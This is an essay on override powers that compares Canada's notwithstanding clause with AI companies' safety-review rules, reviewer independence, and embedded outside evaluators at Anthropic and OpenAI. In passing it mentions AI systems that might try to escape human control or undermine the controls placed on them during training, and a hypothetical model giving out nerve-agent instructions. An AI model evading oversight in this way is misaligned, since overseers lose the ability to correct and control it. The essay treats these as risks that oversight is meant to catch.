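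A company has to reconsider a decision to release weights before it publishes them. Under the short list of blocks that management can't override, it could not publish the weights of a model that was safe only with removable safeguards. A company that rejected such a list could still slow the decision down, for example by limiting the first declaration to 90 days of hosted access and requiring a new finding and a second declaration before anyone publishes the weights. By then the reviewer would have three months of logs, and critics would have had time to object.

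This would help only if the reviewer tested a version of the model with its safeguards removed, and assumed that some of the people who download it will be more skilled and more patient than the testers. Hosted customers use the model with the company's filters in place, but anyone with the weights can remove the filters and retrain the model for another purpose. Three months of hosted use without incident would therefore be poor evidence that publishing the weights is safe.

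The waiting period also lets people protest a release while it can still be stopped. Ontario's unions won after the bill had become law, which was still in time because a legislature can deem a statute never to have been in force. Nobody can undo the publication of a file that thousands of people have downloaded, so anyone who wants to stop a release needs to know about the plan while the company still has the only copy.

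## Can an override come before the reviewer has ruled?

Section 33 does not require a legislature to wait for a court to rule before using an override, and recently most haven't waited. Some Canadian overrides have responded to a ruling, such as the one in Quebec's sign law of 1988. But of the ten or so laws passed with an override since 2018, only two clearly answered a court's finding against the government: Ontario's advertising law and a Saskatchewan law of 2018 on funding for Catholic schools.

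A legislature that overrides pre-emptively has to guess how the court would rule. Saskatchewan seems to have guessed wrong in 1986. It passed a law ending a strike by government employees and protected it with an override, because the province's appeal court had ruled that an earlier strike ban violated freedom of association. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling the next year, so the new law probably never needed the override.

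Saskatchewan's later law on pupils' names and pronouns falls somewhere in between. *Saskatchewan (Minister of Education) v UR Pride Centre* (Court of Appeal for Saskatchewan, 2025) sets out the dates. The government adopted the parental-consent rule as a policy on 22 August 2023. Nine days later UR Pride, a centre for sexual and gender diversity, went to court. On 28 September a judge ordered the government to stop enforcing the policy until the case was over. The legislature then put much the same rule into the Education Act and added an override. The judge's order was temporary, so a court had warned the legislature but had not yet ruled on whether the policy violated Charter rights.

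Having to guess in advance which rights to override can hurt the legislature too. Saskatchewan's declaration covers sections 2, 7 and 15 of the Charter but not section 12, which forbids cruel and unusual treatment or punishment. UR Pride can therefore still ask a court to strike the law down under section 12. Quebec avoids this by listing every right that section 33 allows it to override.

### What *Ford* decided

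In *Ford v. Quebec*, businesses challenged provincial rules that required them to use French names and French-only signs. Quebec had protected the rules with two overrides, the blanket one of 1982 and another in 1983. The challengers argued that a legislature should at least have to connect its law to the rights it was overriding, so that people could see what was at stake.

The Court heard one theory that section 33 preserves the supremacy of legislatures, and another that overriding rights is so serious that it should happen only after a fully informed democratic debate. The judges found neither theory much help and relied on the text of the clause, which requires only an express declaration. They also said a legislature should be able to list every available right at once because it may not be able to predict which rights a challenger could successfully invoke.

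This is a sensible point about foresight, but accepting it makes a declaration much less informative. A voter who reads that a law operates despite "sections 2 and 7 to 15" learns that the government wants to avoid court review, but not which right it expects to restrict or whom the restriction will affect.

Quebec still lost the case. The blanket override had expired by the time the Court ruled. The second override protected the sign rule from the Canadian Charter until 1 February 1989, but the Court struck the rule down under Quebec's own charter of rights.

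*Ford* settled what a legislature must do to make a valid override. If someone challenges a law protected by one, the judge can't strike it down, but *Ford* left open whether she can still issue a judicial declaration, a formal statement that the law unjustifiably infringes rights even though it stays in force.

### Two appeal courts disagree

In 2024, Quebec's Court of Appeal declined to rule on whether Bill 21, the province's secularism law, violated the rights it overrode. The court thought it would be contradictory to let a legislature escape certain rights and then test its law against them. Doing so would impose "a kind of penalty" for using the clause, because the government would have to defend the law in court even though the court couldn't strike it down. The government would have to either argue that the law respected the Charter, which would mean its own override was unnecessary,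 or concede that it had violated people's rights. The judges preferred to leave the question to citizens, who can vote, lobby their representatives and sign petitions.

Saskatchewan's Court of Appeal disagreed in August 2025, by four judges to one. Chief Justice Robert Leurer, writing for the majority, started with the wording of section 33, which lets an Act "operate" despite a right. The declaration therefore affects the Act and leaves the right unchanged. He contrasted this with section 32, which delayed the equality guarantee for three years after 1982. There the drafters wrote that the right itself would have no effect.

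Leurer's second argument relied on the five-year limit. If an override changed what a right meant, the meaning would change back when the override expired. "The Charter is not written in disappearing ink," he wrote. So the legal standard remains while the override lasts, and judges know how to apply it.

The provincial government argued that section 33 gives legislatures the last word. Leurer agreed, but he thought the last word was different from the only word. He saw no principled reason to welcome a court's opinion before an override but forbid it afterwards. He also pointed out that Canadian judges often make declarations that lead to no other remedy. In 2024, for example, the Supreme Court held that a First Nation had sued too late over a breach of its treaty rights, but allowed its request for a declaration to go ahead.

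The Court of Appeal for Saskatchewan decided only that a trial judge has the power to rule on whether the law on names and pronouns infringes anyone's rights, and it left that judge free to decline.

Saskatchewan's judges have the better argument about timing. When Ontario used the clause in 2021, the judgment against its advertising limits stayed on the record, and anyone could read the judge's objections. Since an override passed after a ruling doesn't erase the court's findings, it would be odd if passing one earlier prevented the court from making them. The Quebec court's worry about pointless litigation is fair, but judges can decline to rule where a declaration would achieve nothing.

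### The Supreme Court's ruling of November 2026

The Bill 21 case went to the Supreme Court as *English Montreal School Board v. Quebec (Attorney General)*. The trial judge had upheld most of the law in 2021 but exempted English-language schools and members of Quebec's legislature, the National Assembly. The appeal court removed the exemption for schools. The Supreme Court heard the case over four days in March 2026, including arguments from a record 51 outside parties. CBA National Magazine reported that seven of the nine judges took part, as one had recused himself and another sat out the hearing.

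The judges published their decision on 27 November. Double Aspect's *Dark Magic, and Its Unmasking* (2026), a post on a Canadian law blog, counts four separate opinions and 955 paragraphs. The judgment lists four of the seven judges as "dissenting in part".

According to the official summary by staff of the Supreme Court of Canada, six of the seven judges held that Quebec had validly used its override power pre-emptively. Chief Justice Richard Wagner wrote that an override's validity does not depend on "the existence of a prior judicial decision", or on any justification. Mach (2026) reported in *SCC rules Quebec’s Bill 21 is valid, legislatures face few limits* that Wagner and two colleagues recognised no limits on the power beyond those in the text of the clause.

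Bill 21 required members of the National Assembly, among others, to keep their faces uncovered while carrying out public functions. All seven judges held that applying this rule to members violated the democratic rights in section 3, which a legislature cannot override. A woman who wears a niqab can therefore sit in the National Assembly, although the law still bars her from teaching in a public school. The challengers' other arguments failed, including a claim based on minority-language schooling, rejected five to two, and one based on equality between the sexes, rejected four to three.

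The votes on judicial declarations are harder to add up. This is how the judges divided, following Hartery's count:

| Judges | May a court declare that a protected law infringes rights? | Would they have done so here? |
|---|---|---|
| Wagner, Côté and Rowe | No | No |
| Karakatsanis, Kasirer and O'Bonsawin | Yes | Yes |
| Martin | Yes | No, because she would have struck the law down |

Four judges thought that courts have the power to issue a declaration, but only three wanted to use it. Justice Sheilah Martin wrote that she would have made a declaration if she had not found a breach of the sex-equality guarantee. In her view, that breach defeated the override altogether. Because she relied on the breach instead, the Court issued no declaration. Double Aspect calls her choice puzzling.

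Commentators disagree about what this means for the next case. In *SCC’s Bill 21 ruling offers new tool to challenge notwithstanding clause uses*, an article in Canadian Lawyer magazine, Mach (2026) wrote that the Court had "settled a much-debated question". In *What the Supreme Court got right, and very wrong*, Macfarlane (2026) also treats the four votes as a majority, and thinks that majority was right. The official summary lists the point among the matters decided, but such summaries are not part of the judges' reasons.

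Hartery thinks the answer is unclear. The judgment's list of holdings includes the declaration as one that three judges, dissenting in part, would have made. On his reading, only Justice Nicholas Kasirer had to decide the question, because the other three in favour would have struck the law down on other grounds. Their comments on declarations may therefore not bind later courts.

Trial judges will probably follow the four for now, since they are unlikely to be praised for ignoring them. But the question will soon return to the Court, where nine judges are due to hear the Saskatchewan appeal, which is mostly about declarations, in March 2027. Martin left the Court on 30 November 2026. If the other six judges from the Quebec case hold to their views, three will be for declarations and three against. Each side will then need two of the remaining three votes, which belong to Martin's successor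 and the two judges who missed the Quebec case.

### Is a ruling without force worth having?

A declaration does not change how the law operates, so its value depends on who pays attention to it. Justice Andromache Karakatsanis wrote that declarations can "promote democratic accountability by informing citizens" about how their representatives have overridden rights. Eric Freeman, a lawyer for UR Pride, told Mach that people also benefit when an impartial judge confirms that the government has violated their rights.

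The challengers in the Quebec case argued more specifically that a declaration would inform both the legislature and the public when the override came up for renewal, according to Canadian Lawyer's report on the hearing, *‘We’re not teetering on the edge… of fascism’*. *Bill 21 is ‘anti-religious ideology,’ bishops say* (Amundson, 2026) reports that the federal government's lawyer, Guy Pratte, also told the Court that section 33 does not cancel rights or stop judges from giving an opinion when a law violates them.

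Quebec's lawyers replied that giving such opinions is not a court's job and warned of an "Americanization" of the Canadian judicial system. An article in Policy Options (2026) argued that the text of the clause clearly lets governments prevent courts from ruling, and that judges shouldn't use unwritten principles to get around it. The underlying democratic worry is that if a court formally condemns a law, the government has to defend itself against a highly prestigious opponent, even though the constitution gave it the right to go ahead.

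Declarations may also make little difference. Most Quebecers supported Bill 21 through years of public criticism, and a declaration from a court in Ottawa might have annoyed them more than persuaded them. Double Aspect welcomes the power but expects its practical effects to be limited. But Shalini Konanur, who runs a legal clinic in Ontario, told Mach that the ruling gives public interest groups a reason to sue even when they can't get a law struck down.

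The most convincing argument for declarations is the one about renewal. If there had been a trial before Quebec renewed its override in 2024, both sides would have had to call witnesses to give new evidence on how the law had worked, and the judge would have had to explain which witnesses she believed. Legislators could still have renewed the override, but they would have had her detailed finding when they voted.

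A legislature can also restrain itself. A bill in Canada's Senate would regulate how the federal Parliament uses the clause. Such rules could, for example, make Parliament wait for a ruling before declaring an override. They would not bind the provinces, and a later majority could presumably try to repeal them.

### When a company skips the review

At an AI company, a pre-emptive override means releasing a model before the safety reviewer has reported. OpenAI's rules allow this, since its leadership may decide without the Safety Advisory Group. A company can also skip a review without any special power, if somebody decides that the model doesn't need one.

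Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, described such a case at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. She testified that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had wrongly told her that a model did not have to go through the deployment safety board. OpenAI and Microsoft ran this board jointly to review models before release.

Keach Hagey had already told a similar story in *The Optimist*, her 2025 biography of Altman. In her account, the model was GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023. Altman told Murati that the legal department had said the model could skip the board. Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who told her he had not said that.

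This evidence is limited, because it concerns a private conversation and Altman may have misunderstood his lawyers. But the case shows a weakness in the model rule for declared overrides. An executive who believes that no review is required has nothing to override, so he has no reason to sign a declaration. The review depended on one senior person, Murati, deciding to check the message. If she had accepted it, OpenAI could have released the model without review while everybody involved thought they were following the rules.

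Testimony at the trial also covered Microsoft's early use of GPT-4 in India. In June 2024, the New York Times had reported a former OpenAI employee's claim that Microsoft tested the unreleased model there in Bing without the board's approval. Microsoft disputed this at the time. Hagey also describes an unapproved test in India, and says OpenAI's independent directors learned of it only because an employee mentioned it to one of them after a board meeting.

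In this case, the company that went ahead before the reviewer had ruled was a partner with its own access to the model. A rule that binds only the developer's chief executive would not cover that partner. The developer would have to count a partner's live test as a release and write that into the contract before handing over the model.

Quebec's pre-emptive override was far more open than either of these episodes. Legislators voted on a printed declaration, so opponents knew what the government had done on the day it passed, and they could sue. When a company skips a review, outsiders may see only a product launch.

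Canadian governments also have a better reason than AI developers to use an override before a ruling. More than seven years passed between the enactment of Bill 21 and the Supreme Court's ruling on it. A government that had to wait for a final judgment before using the clause could spend two terms in office not knowing whether its law would survive. A safety review usually takes days or weeks, so a chief executive can wait for the report. The reasoning in *Ford*, that a legislature can't predict what a court will find, therefore applies poorly to AI developers.

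### What a rule loses without a finding

Suppose one new model in ten has a dangerous flaw, and the reviewer's tests catch the flaw 80% of the time but wrongly flag 10% of sound models. Out of a hundred models, the tests would block eight dangerous ones and nine sound ones. A blocked model therefore has a 47% chance of being dangerous (8 out of 17). Of the 83 models that pass, two (about 2.4%) are dangerous.

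A chief executive who overrides a block has to defend releasing a model that is about as likely as not to be dangerous. If she overrides before the reviewer rules and skips the tests, she can honestly put the risk at 10%, even when the tests would have raised it to 47%. Skipping the tests makes the model no safer, but it keeps her and anyone who might have questioned her from learning something that would make the release hard to justify.

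Most of the model rule stops working if the override comes before the reviewer has ruled. The declaration is supposed to include the reviewer's complete finding, but there isn't one, so the chief executive can't say whether she disputes or accepts it. The reviewer has little to publish in reply except a complaint about being left out. If the release goes badly, nobody can establish whether a review would have caught the problem, because the only evidence will come from tests run after people know what to look for.

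The short list of blocks that management can't override would fail in the same way. A company might promise never to release a model if the reviewer has found that it could significantly help people make biological weapons. Management could release such a model without breaking the promise by keeping the reviewer from finding out. The fourth item on the list covers required tests that management has prevented. It should stop this, but only if someone other than management decides which tests are required.

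Two additions to the model rule would close most of the gap. The company could treat every model as blocked until the reviewer gives a written finding, as universities must do with studies on human volunteers. It could also let the reviewer decide whether a model needs review at all, as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group already does in unclear cases. Under this rule, Murati would have asked the reviewer, and a mistaken message about the lawyers' opinion would not have mattered.

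If an override had to wait for a finding, a reviewer could stop any release by never finishing. OpenAI's ban on filibusters addresses this problem, but letting management go ahead with no finding at all is drastic. A company could set a deadline instead. If the reviewer hasn't finished within, say, ten working days of receiving the model, it would have to issue a provisional finding that lists what it has tested, what it has found and what it still doesn't know. The chief executive could then override that finding by open declaration.

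Suppose the reviewer of the power-station model has run only 20 of the planned 50 tests by the deadline, and the filter has failed once. One failure in 20 is weak evidence, because a filter that fails 2% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing at least once in 20 tests. But the chief executive would have to write that she was releasing the model with one failure so far and 30 tests still to run. Her customers would probably ask why she couldn't wait for the rest.

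An exception for emergencies is reasonable. Suppose a company discovers that a model it has released will give out instructions for making a nerve agent, and engineers have a corrected version ready that evening. Keeping the old version running for ten days while the reviewer examines the new one would be absurd. The company could first try restricting or withdrawing the old model, which needs no override. If hospitals or other essential services depend on the old model, the chief executive could sign a declaration that lets the corrected version run for 72 hours without a finding from the reviewer.

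The reviewer would start work at once, much as the Saskatchewan judges wanted courts to be able to rule on a law already in force. After 72 hours, the company would have to withdraw the new version unless the reviewer had signed off or the chief executive chose to override a written finding. This exception could never cover publishing a model's weights.

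## What changes when the reviewer works for the person who can overrule it

Making management wait for a written finding helps only if the reviewer feels free to write an unwelcome one. Canadian judges can rule against a government without risking their jobs or their pay. A safety reviewer at an AI company who finds a plan unsafe usually has to say so to her own employer. If she keeps quiet, management can release the model without needing an override.

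### What makes a judge independent

In the early 1980s an Ontario judge declined to hear a driving case because he doubted that his court was separate enough from the provincial government. The Charter guarantees anyone charged with an offence a hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal, so when the dispute reached the Supreme Court as *Valente v. The Queen* (1985), the Court had to decide what independence requires. It treated impartiality as a state of mind and independence as a question of the judge's status in relation to the executive (Beaudoin, *The Valente Case*, 2015), so even a perfectly honest judge could fail the independence requirement.

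The Court set three conditions. The first is security of tenure, which Justice Gerald Le Dain described as tenure "secure against interference by the Executive or other appointing authority" (quoted by the legal research service Alexi). A fixed term can be enough if the government can't end it early at its discretion. The second is financial security, a right to a salary that the executive can't cut to punish the judge. The third is that courts control the administrative decisions that directly affect judging, such as which judge hears which case. The Court found that the Ontario judge met all three conditions.

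A government that can reorganize a court can undermine its independence even when each judge is protected. *Judicial Independence* (2019), a primer from the Centre for Constitutional Studies, therefore distinguishes the independence of each judge from that of the court as an institution. Both kinds of independence matter more because, as the Canadian Judicial Council notes in *Why Judicial Independence Matters*, governments are often parties to the cases that judges decide. An AI developer's management is in effect a party to every safety review, since the reviewer is judging management's own product.

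| Condition | Canadian judge | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security of tenure | Removal only for cause, after a hearing | One-year terms, renewable by leadership | No stated term or rule on removal |
| Financial security | Salary protected by law | No stated rule on members' pay or shares | No stated rule on the officer's pay or shares |
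| Administrative control | Courts assign judges and schedule cases | Can ask for more tests, but leadership provides the resources | Oversees resources for the policy, within a company that management runs |

Neither reviewer has anything like a judge's protection, including on pay. Anthropic bars its outside reviewers, and everyone above them in their own organisation, from having a financial interest in the company. Its policy places no similar restriction on the Responsible Scaling Officer. If a reviewer owns $2 million of her employer's shares and a delayed launch would cut the share price by 3%, blocking the launch costs her $60,000 even if nobody holds the decision against her.

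OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The dispute over whether OpenAI disbanded the team centres on administrative control. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who denied that the team had been disbanded and said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report by 18 August. According to TNW, nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams now handle areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

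This arrangement may work better, because specialists who sit with the engineers can spot problems early, whereas a central team's warnings may be filed and ignored. But management could make the change by itself, and that matters for the reviewer's independence. A Canadian government that disliked a court's rulings could not divide the court's judges among the ministries they had ruled against. The team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, moved after about five months to a narrower job studying AI systems that improve themselves.

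### How dependence weakens a review

Dependence can affect a review before the reviewer has read any test results. A chief executive who appoints the reviewer will probably choose somebody whose judgement she trusts, and even if she acts in good faith, she is likely to trust people who see risk roughly as she does. Prime ministers choose judges too, and presumably have similar preferences, but they can't take an appointment back. A Supreme Court judge may serve until 75, under several governments.

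The reviewer also depends on colleagues for information. People who challenge a law in court bring their own evidence and lawyers, but a company's reviewer mostly sees what other staff have decided to test and report. If a filter fails three tests out of 50, and the product team repeats the tests with easier prompts and submits only the second set, the reviewer could sign off on a bad filter in good faith. Anthropic reduces this danger somewhat by asking colleagues to look for weaknesses in its Risk Reports, but they work for the company too.

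A reviewer who works for the person who can overrule her may be afraid to report what she sees. At Morton Thiokol, managers reversed their engineers' advice before the Challenger launch to accommodate a customer. A reviewer inside an AI company may worry more about losing her job than about pleasing a customer. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, and the company and the three disagree about why.

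*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Balesni and Korbak had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. He said OpenAI told him orally that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it. In a joint letter, the three wrote that such abrupt dismissals were making their former colleagues afraid to speak up.

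CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reports OpenAI's reply that an investigation had found clear violations of its policies on sensitive information. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) reports that the company denied firing the three researchers for warning about AI's dangers. OpenAI has not published its specific reasons, so outsiders can't tell who is right. The published accounts also don't describe any of the three as having blocked a release. Even if OpenAI acted properly, colleagues may become more cautious because they can't check its reasons. A hearing and a stated cause, like those a judge would get, would protect employees from unfair dismissal and reassure their colleagues when a dismissal is fair.

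Even a brave reviewer may have little control over the public record. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the same report in which Anthropic was less sure. Its central estimate was just below two, and it considered an overall figure above two plausible. METR read the private version and calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

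The public wording was true of that estimate, but a reader could easily have imagined a much lower number. The difference also matters because, under Anthropic's own rules, a doubling in the pace of AI progress is one sign that its models have crossed the threshold for automating AI research. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. An employee who thought the same would have had to either persuade her managers to change the sentence or criticise them in public.

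### When is it worth speaking up?

A simple model, with invented numbers, shows how much difference fear could make. Let *p* be the chance that an AI model has a serious fault. Let *L* be the reviewer's loss if she says nothing and the model does have a serious fault, perhaps because people blame her. Let *c* be her loss from blocking, such as a worse chance of reappointment. A purely self-interested reviewer blocks when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*, that is, when *p* is greater than *c*/*L*.

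If *L* is 20 and *c* is 1, she blocks whenever the chance of a serious fault is above 5%. If *c* rises to 6, she blocks only if the chance is above 30%. With the same 15% estimate of the risk, she would block the release in the first case but not in the second, where she has more to fear.

Suppose 20 out of 100 releases have a visible fault. In 16 of them, the fault has a 5% to 30% chance of being serious, and in the other four the chance is above 30%. Management overrules a quarter of all blocks.

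| | Independent reviewer | Dependent reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 20 | 4 |
| Overrides | 5 | 1 |
| Releases that go out with a visible fault | 5 | 17 |

The company with the dependent reviewer releases more than three times as many faulty models, yet it has only one override on record. A board that judged the two companies by their overrides would praise the wrong one. A company that publishes a running count of overrides, as suggested earlier, should therefore also publish how many releases the reviewer blocked and how many models she approved that later turned out to have a serious fault.

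In this example, independence reduces serious faults but delays more releases. Suppose the doubtful faults each have a 15% chance of being serious and the four worst each have a 50% chance. If management overrules four blocks on doubtful faults and one on the worst, the company with the independent reviewer releases about 1.1 serious faults on average, compared with 2.9 at the other company. But the company with the independent reviewer also holds up about ten more releases over faults that would have been minor. Those delays would easily be worthwhile if they prevented two disasters, but might not be if they only prevented two embarrassing bugs.

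The calculation assumes that management overrules both reviewers at the same rate. An executive who faced 20 blocks might overrule a larger share of them. But she would have to overrule 17 before as many faulty models went out as under the dependent reviewer, and all 17 decisions would be on record.

Real reviewers also have consciences and professional pride, so many will block a release even when doing so harms them personally. The effect is probably weaker for them than in the model. Governments offer evidence on whether people inside one hierarchy object openly and what happens when they do.

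### Officials who ask ministers for a written order

In Britain, the most senior official in a government department is usually its accounting officer, who answers personally to Parliament for how the department spends money. The official works for a minister but must check that proposals are lawful, proper, practical and good value. *Ministerial Directions*, the government's collection of ministers' formal orders to these officials, sets out what happens when a proposal falls short. The official first raises the problem with the minister, and should ask for a written direction if the minister still wants to go ahead. Since 2011 the government has published these directions unless there is a reason to keep them confidential.

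Under this procedure, an accounting officer who stays silent may have to defend a bad project before a parliamentary committee, so *L* is high. Asking for a direction is a recognised part of the job, which lowers *c*, and the minister then takes responsibility. Northern Ireland has a similar system. *Ministerial Directions*, the guidance from its Department of Finance, gives officials an "acid test" of whether they could justify the activity if asked to defend it.

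In 2015 Richard Heaton, the top official at the Cabinet Office, advised against a £3 million grant to the charity Kids Company. Ministers directed him to pay it, and the charity closed within days of receiving the money. In 2022 Matthew Rycroft, the top official at the Home Office, told the home secretary that he lacked evidence that a plan to send asylum seekers to Rwanda would be good value for money. She directed him to proceed. The next government scrapped the plan two years later, after only a few volunteers had gone.

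Heaton went on to run the Ministry of Justice, and Rycroft stayed at the Home Office until 2025, so objecting openly did not end either career. These two cases are encouraging but can't establish a rule, and British officials can still lose their jobs. In 2022 a new chancellor removed the Treasury's top official, Tom Scholar, within days of taking office, though not over a ministerial direction.

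A count of overrides is hard to interpret. The British collection has directions for every year from 2015 to 2026 except 2017, but none from 2011 to 2014. Ministers may have made better decisions in those four years, or officials may have been less willing to request directions. The published list may also be incomplete. When an MP asked whether ministers had issued any confidential directions since July 2024, the Treasury replied that it does not publish such information, according to Parallel Parliament's *Ministerial Powers* (2026).

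A company could reduce that uncertainty by telling an outside auditor about every override, including confidential ones. Northern Ireland does something close to this. Its *List of Ministerial Directions from 2007* (2026) covers directions that departments have reported to the Comptroller and Auditor General, the public official who audits their accounts.

### The order no finance minister has used

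Canada has a declared override outside the Charter. Under section 14 of the Bank of Canada Act, the finance minister may overrule the central bank on monetary policy, including interest rates. The minister must first consult the bank's governor and get the cabinet's approval, then issue a written directive with specific terms and a specified period. The government must publish the directive immediately and put it before Parliament within 15 days, or within 15 days of Parliament's return if it isn't sitting.

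The rule followed a bitter dispute between the government and James Coyne, the governor from 1955 to 1961. Coyne kept money tighter than the government wanted, and it was unclear which of them was responsible for the result. The government tried to remove him with a special Act of Parliament, but the Senate rejected the bill, and Coyne then resigned. His successor, Louis Rasminsky, insisted on a clearer arrangement, and Parliament wrote the directive power into law in 1967.

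No finance minister is known to have used the power. Ministers may hold back because people expect a governor to resign rather than carry out a directive he thinks is wrong, and a public quarrel could frighten investors. Or governors may give way in private before a minister needs to act. The first explanation seems better, because the governor has a seven-year term and can't lose the job merely for disagreeing. Since 1991 the government and the bank have also set the inflation target jointly, so they have less to disagree about.

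The same clean record would deserve much less trust at OpenAI, where the reviewers need leadership to reappoint them every year. If OpenAI adopted section 14 word for word and never used it, outsiders could not tell whether leadership respected its reviewers or the reviewers never objected.

### The approvals of Elevidys

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is a closer comparison, because its scientific staff assess whether a product is ready for the public. In June 2024 the agency widened its approval of Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mostly affects boys. The main trial had not shown a statistically significant benefit on its primary measure of movement, and the FDA's review teams and two senior officials had recommended against the wider approval.

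Peter Marks, who ran the FDA centre responsible for gene therapies, overruled his staff. He argued that secondary results, such as how quickly the boys could get up from the floor, were convincing enough given how serious the disease is. The agency published both his memo and his staff's. Marks had also overruled staff in 2023 to give the drug its first approval, for four- and five-year-olds.

His staff had put their objections in writing twice, knowing that their superior might disagree. They had more protection than most corporate reviewers, including civil-service rules on dismissal and a ban on owning shares in drug companies. These protections, and the expectation that the agency would publish its reviews, made it easier for them to object.

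In 2025 two teenagers who could no longer walk died of acute liver failure after treatment. That July the FDA asked the manufacturer, Sarepta, to stop shipping the drug, and the company paused shipments. The agency soon allowed them to resume for patients who could walk. In November it added its most serious kind of warning to the label and withdrew the approval for patients who couldn't. Marks had left the agency in March 2025, so he no longer had to answer for the decision as an FDA official.

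The staff's main complaint was that the evidence did not show enough benefit, so the deaths don't simply prove them right. But a doubtful benefit makes a risk of death harder to accept, and the 2024 decision had extended the drug to the group in which both patients died. The published memos let doctors and families see that the agency's own experts had disagreed, but the memos did not stop Marks from overruling his staff again. As with the Canadian overrides, disclosure made the decision easier to judge but did not necessarily prevent it.

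### Protecting a reviewer inside the company

An AI company could copy some of these protections. The simplest is a single fixed term, since a reviewer who can't be reappointed has no reason to please whoever makes the appointment. The term should be long enough to cover several major releases, perhaps four years. Only the board should be able to end it early, and only for a stated cause and after hearing her side.

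She would still need another job afterwards, possibly at the same company or at a rival that doesn't want a troublesome reviewer. The company could promise her a year's pay at the end of her term, pay her in cash instead of shares, and keep her bonus separate from launch dates. If these measures reduced *c* from 6 to 2 in the model, her threshold for blocking would fall from 30% to 10%.

Too much security could make the reviewer less willing to block. If nobody can criticise her, she has little to fear from missing a fault, so *L* falls as well. With *c* at 1 and *L* at 2, she would block only when the chance of a serious fault was above 50%. The company should therefore protect her from punishment for blocking but keep a signed record of every finding, including her sign-offs. If that raised *L* to 40 while *c* stayed at 2, the threshold would be 5%.

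Existing protections from retaliation may not cover a reviewer's adverse findings. Anthropic protects staff who report possible breaches of its policy, anonymously if they wish. Its board gets quarterly updates on these reports, and at least one board member must receive any report about the Responsible Scaling Officer. OpenAI also lets any employee raise concerns about breaches of its framework. However, a reviewer who finds a model too dangerous isn't necessarily reporting a breach. If her manager gives her duller work the following month, she may struggle to show that her finding was the reason. A better rule would treat every adverse finding as a protected report and require the board to approve any change to the reviewer's job for a year afterwards.

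Reporting directly to the board would help with information and money too. The reviewer could send each finding to the directors and the chief executive at the same time, so that nobody could soften it first. To set her budget, the company could borrow from how Canada sets judges' pay. Since a 1997 Supreme Court decision, governments there have had to get a recommendation from an independent commission and give reasons if they reject it. The company could likewise require its board to explain in writing why it refused the reviewer's request for more testing. But directors also want the company to succeed, so reporting to them would make the reviewer independent of the chief executive, though not of the company.

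### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2026 both companies went further and gave outsiders access to their internal work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR was getting "employee-like access". Anthropic wants its evaluators to own no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially. The six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic can't veto what they publish but can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

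METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, found that redacted information was not important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text. Redactions mattered more in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other AI developers speed up their work. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and to identify which findings depended on them.

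Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions, since publishing a faster way to build AI could increase the danger. But readers then have to trust METR's judgement on a difficult question, and METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Cotra (2026) worries about this kind of reliance in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argues that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so it's too early to treat evaluators like auditors who check standard claims. Unlike an accountant checking a company's books against agreed rules, METR partly has to work out the rules as it goes.

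OpenAI's programme is narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access in September, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce's access is not comparable to that. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can examine selected tests of how OpenAI's models behave, along with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI approves each staff member and decides on any request for more access. It isn't paying Transluce, though it covers computing costs.

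Transluce controls the text of its report, apart from redactions, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a large gap, because a company may use a model internally for weeks before releasing it, and an outside warning would be most useful during those weeks. The full findings still go to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, and Transluce can take disputes to it. Transluce will also publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

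Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer arrangement, in which six people will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them during training and internal use. Apollo may also explain publicly how OpenAI has limited its work. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported one such limit. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts the evaluators, they must involve the company before having a substantive conversation.

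That restriction could keep evaluators from hearing about a suppressed warning. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators notice what they have missed, and complained that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that this kind of work has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to other employees.

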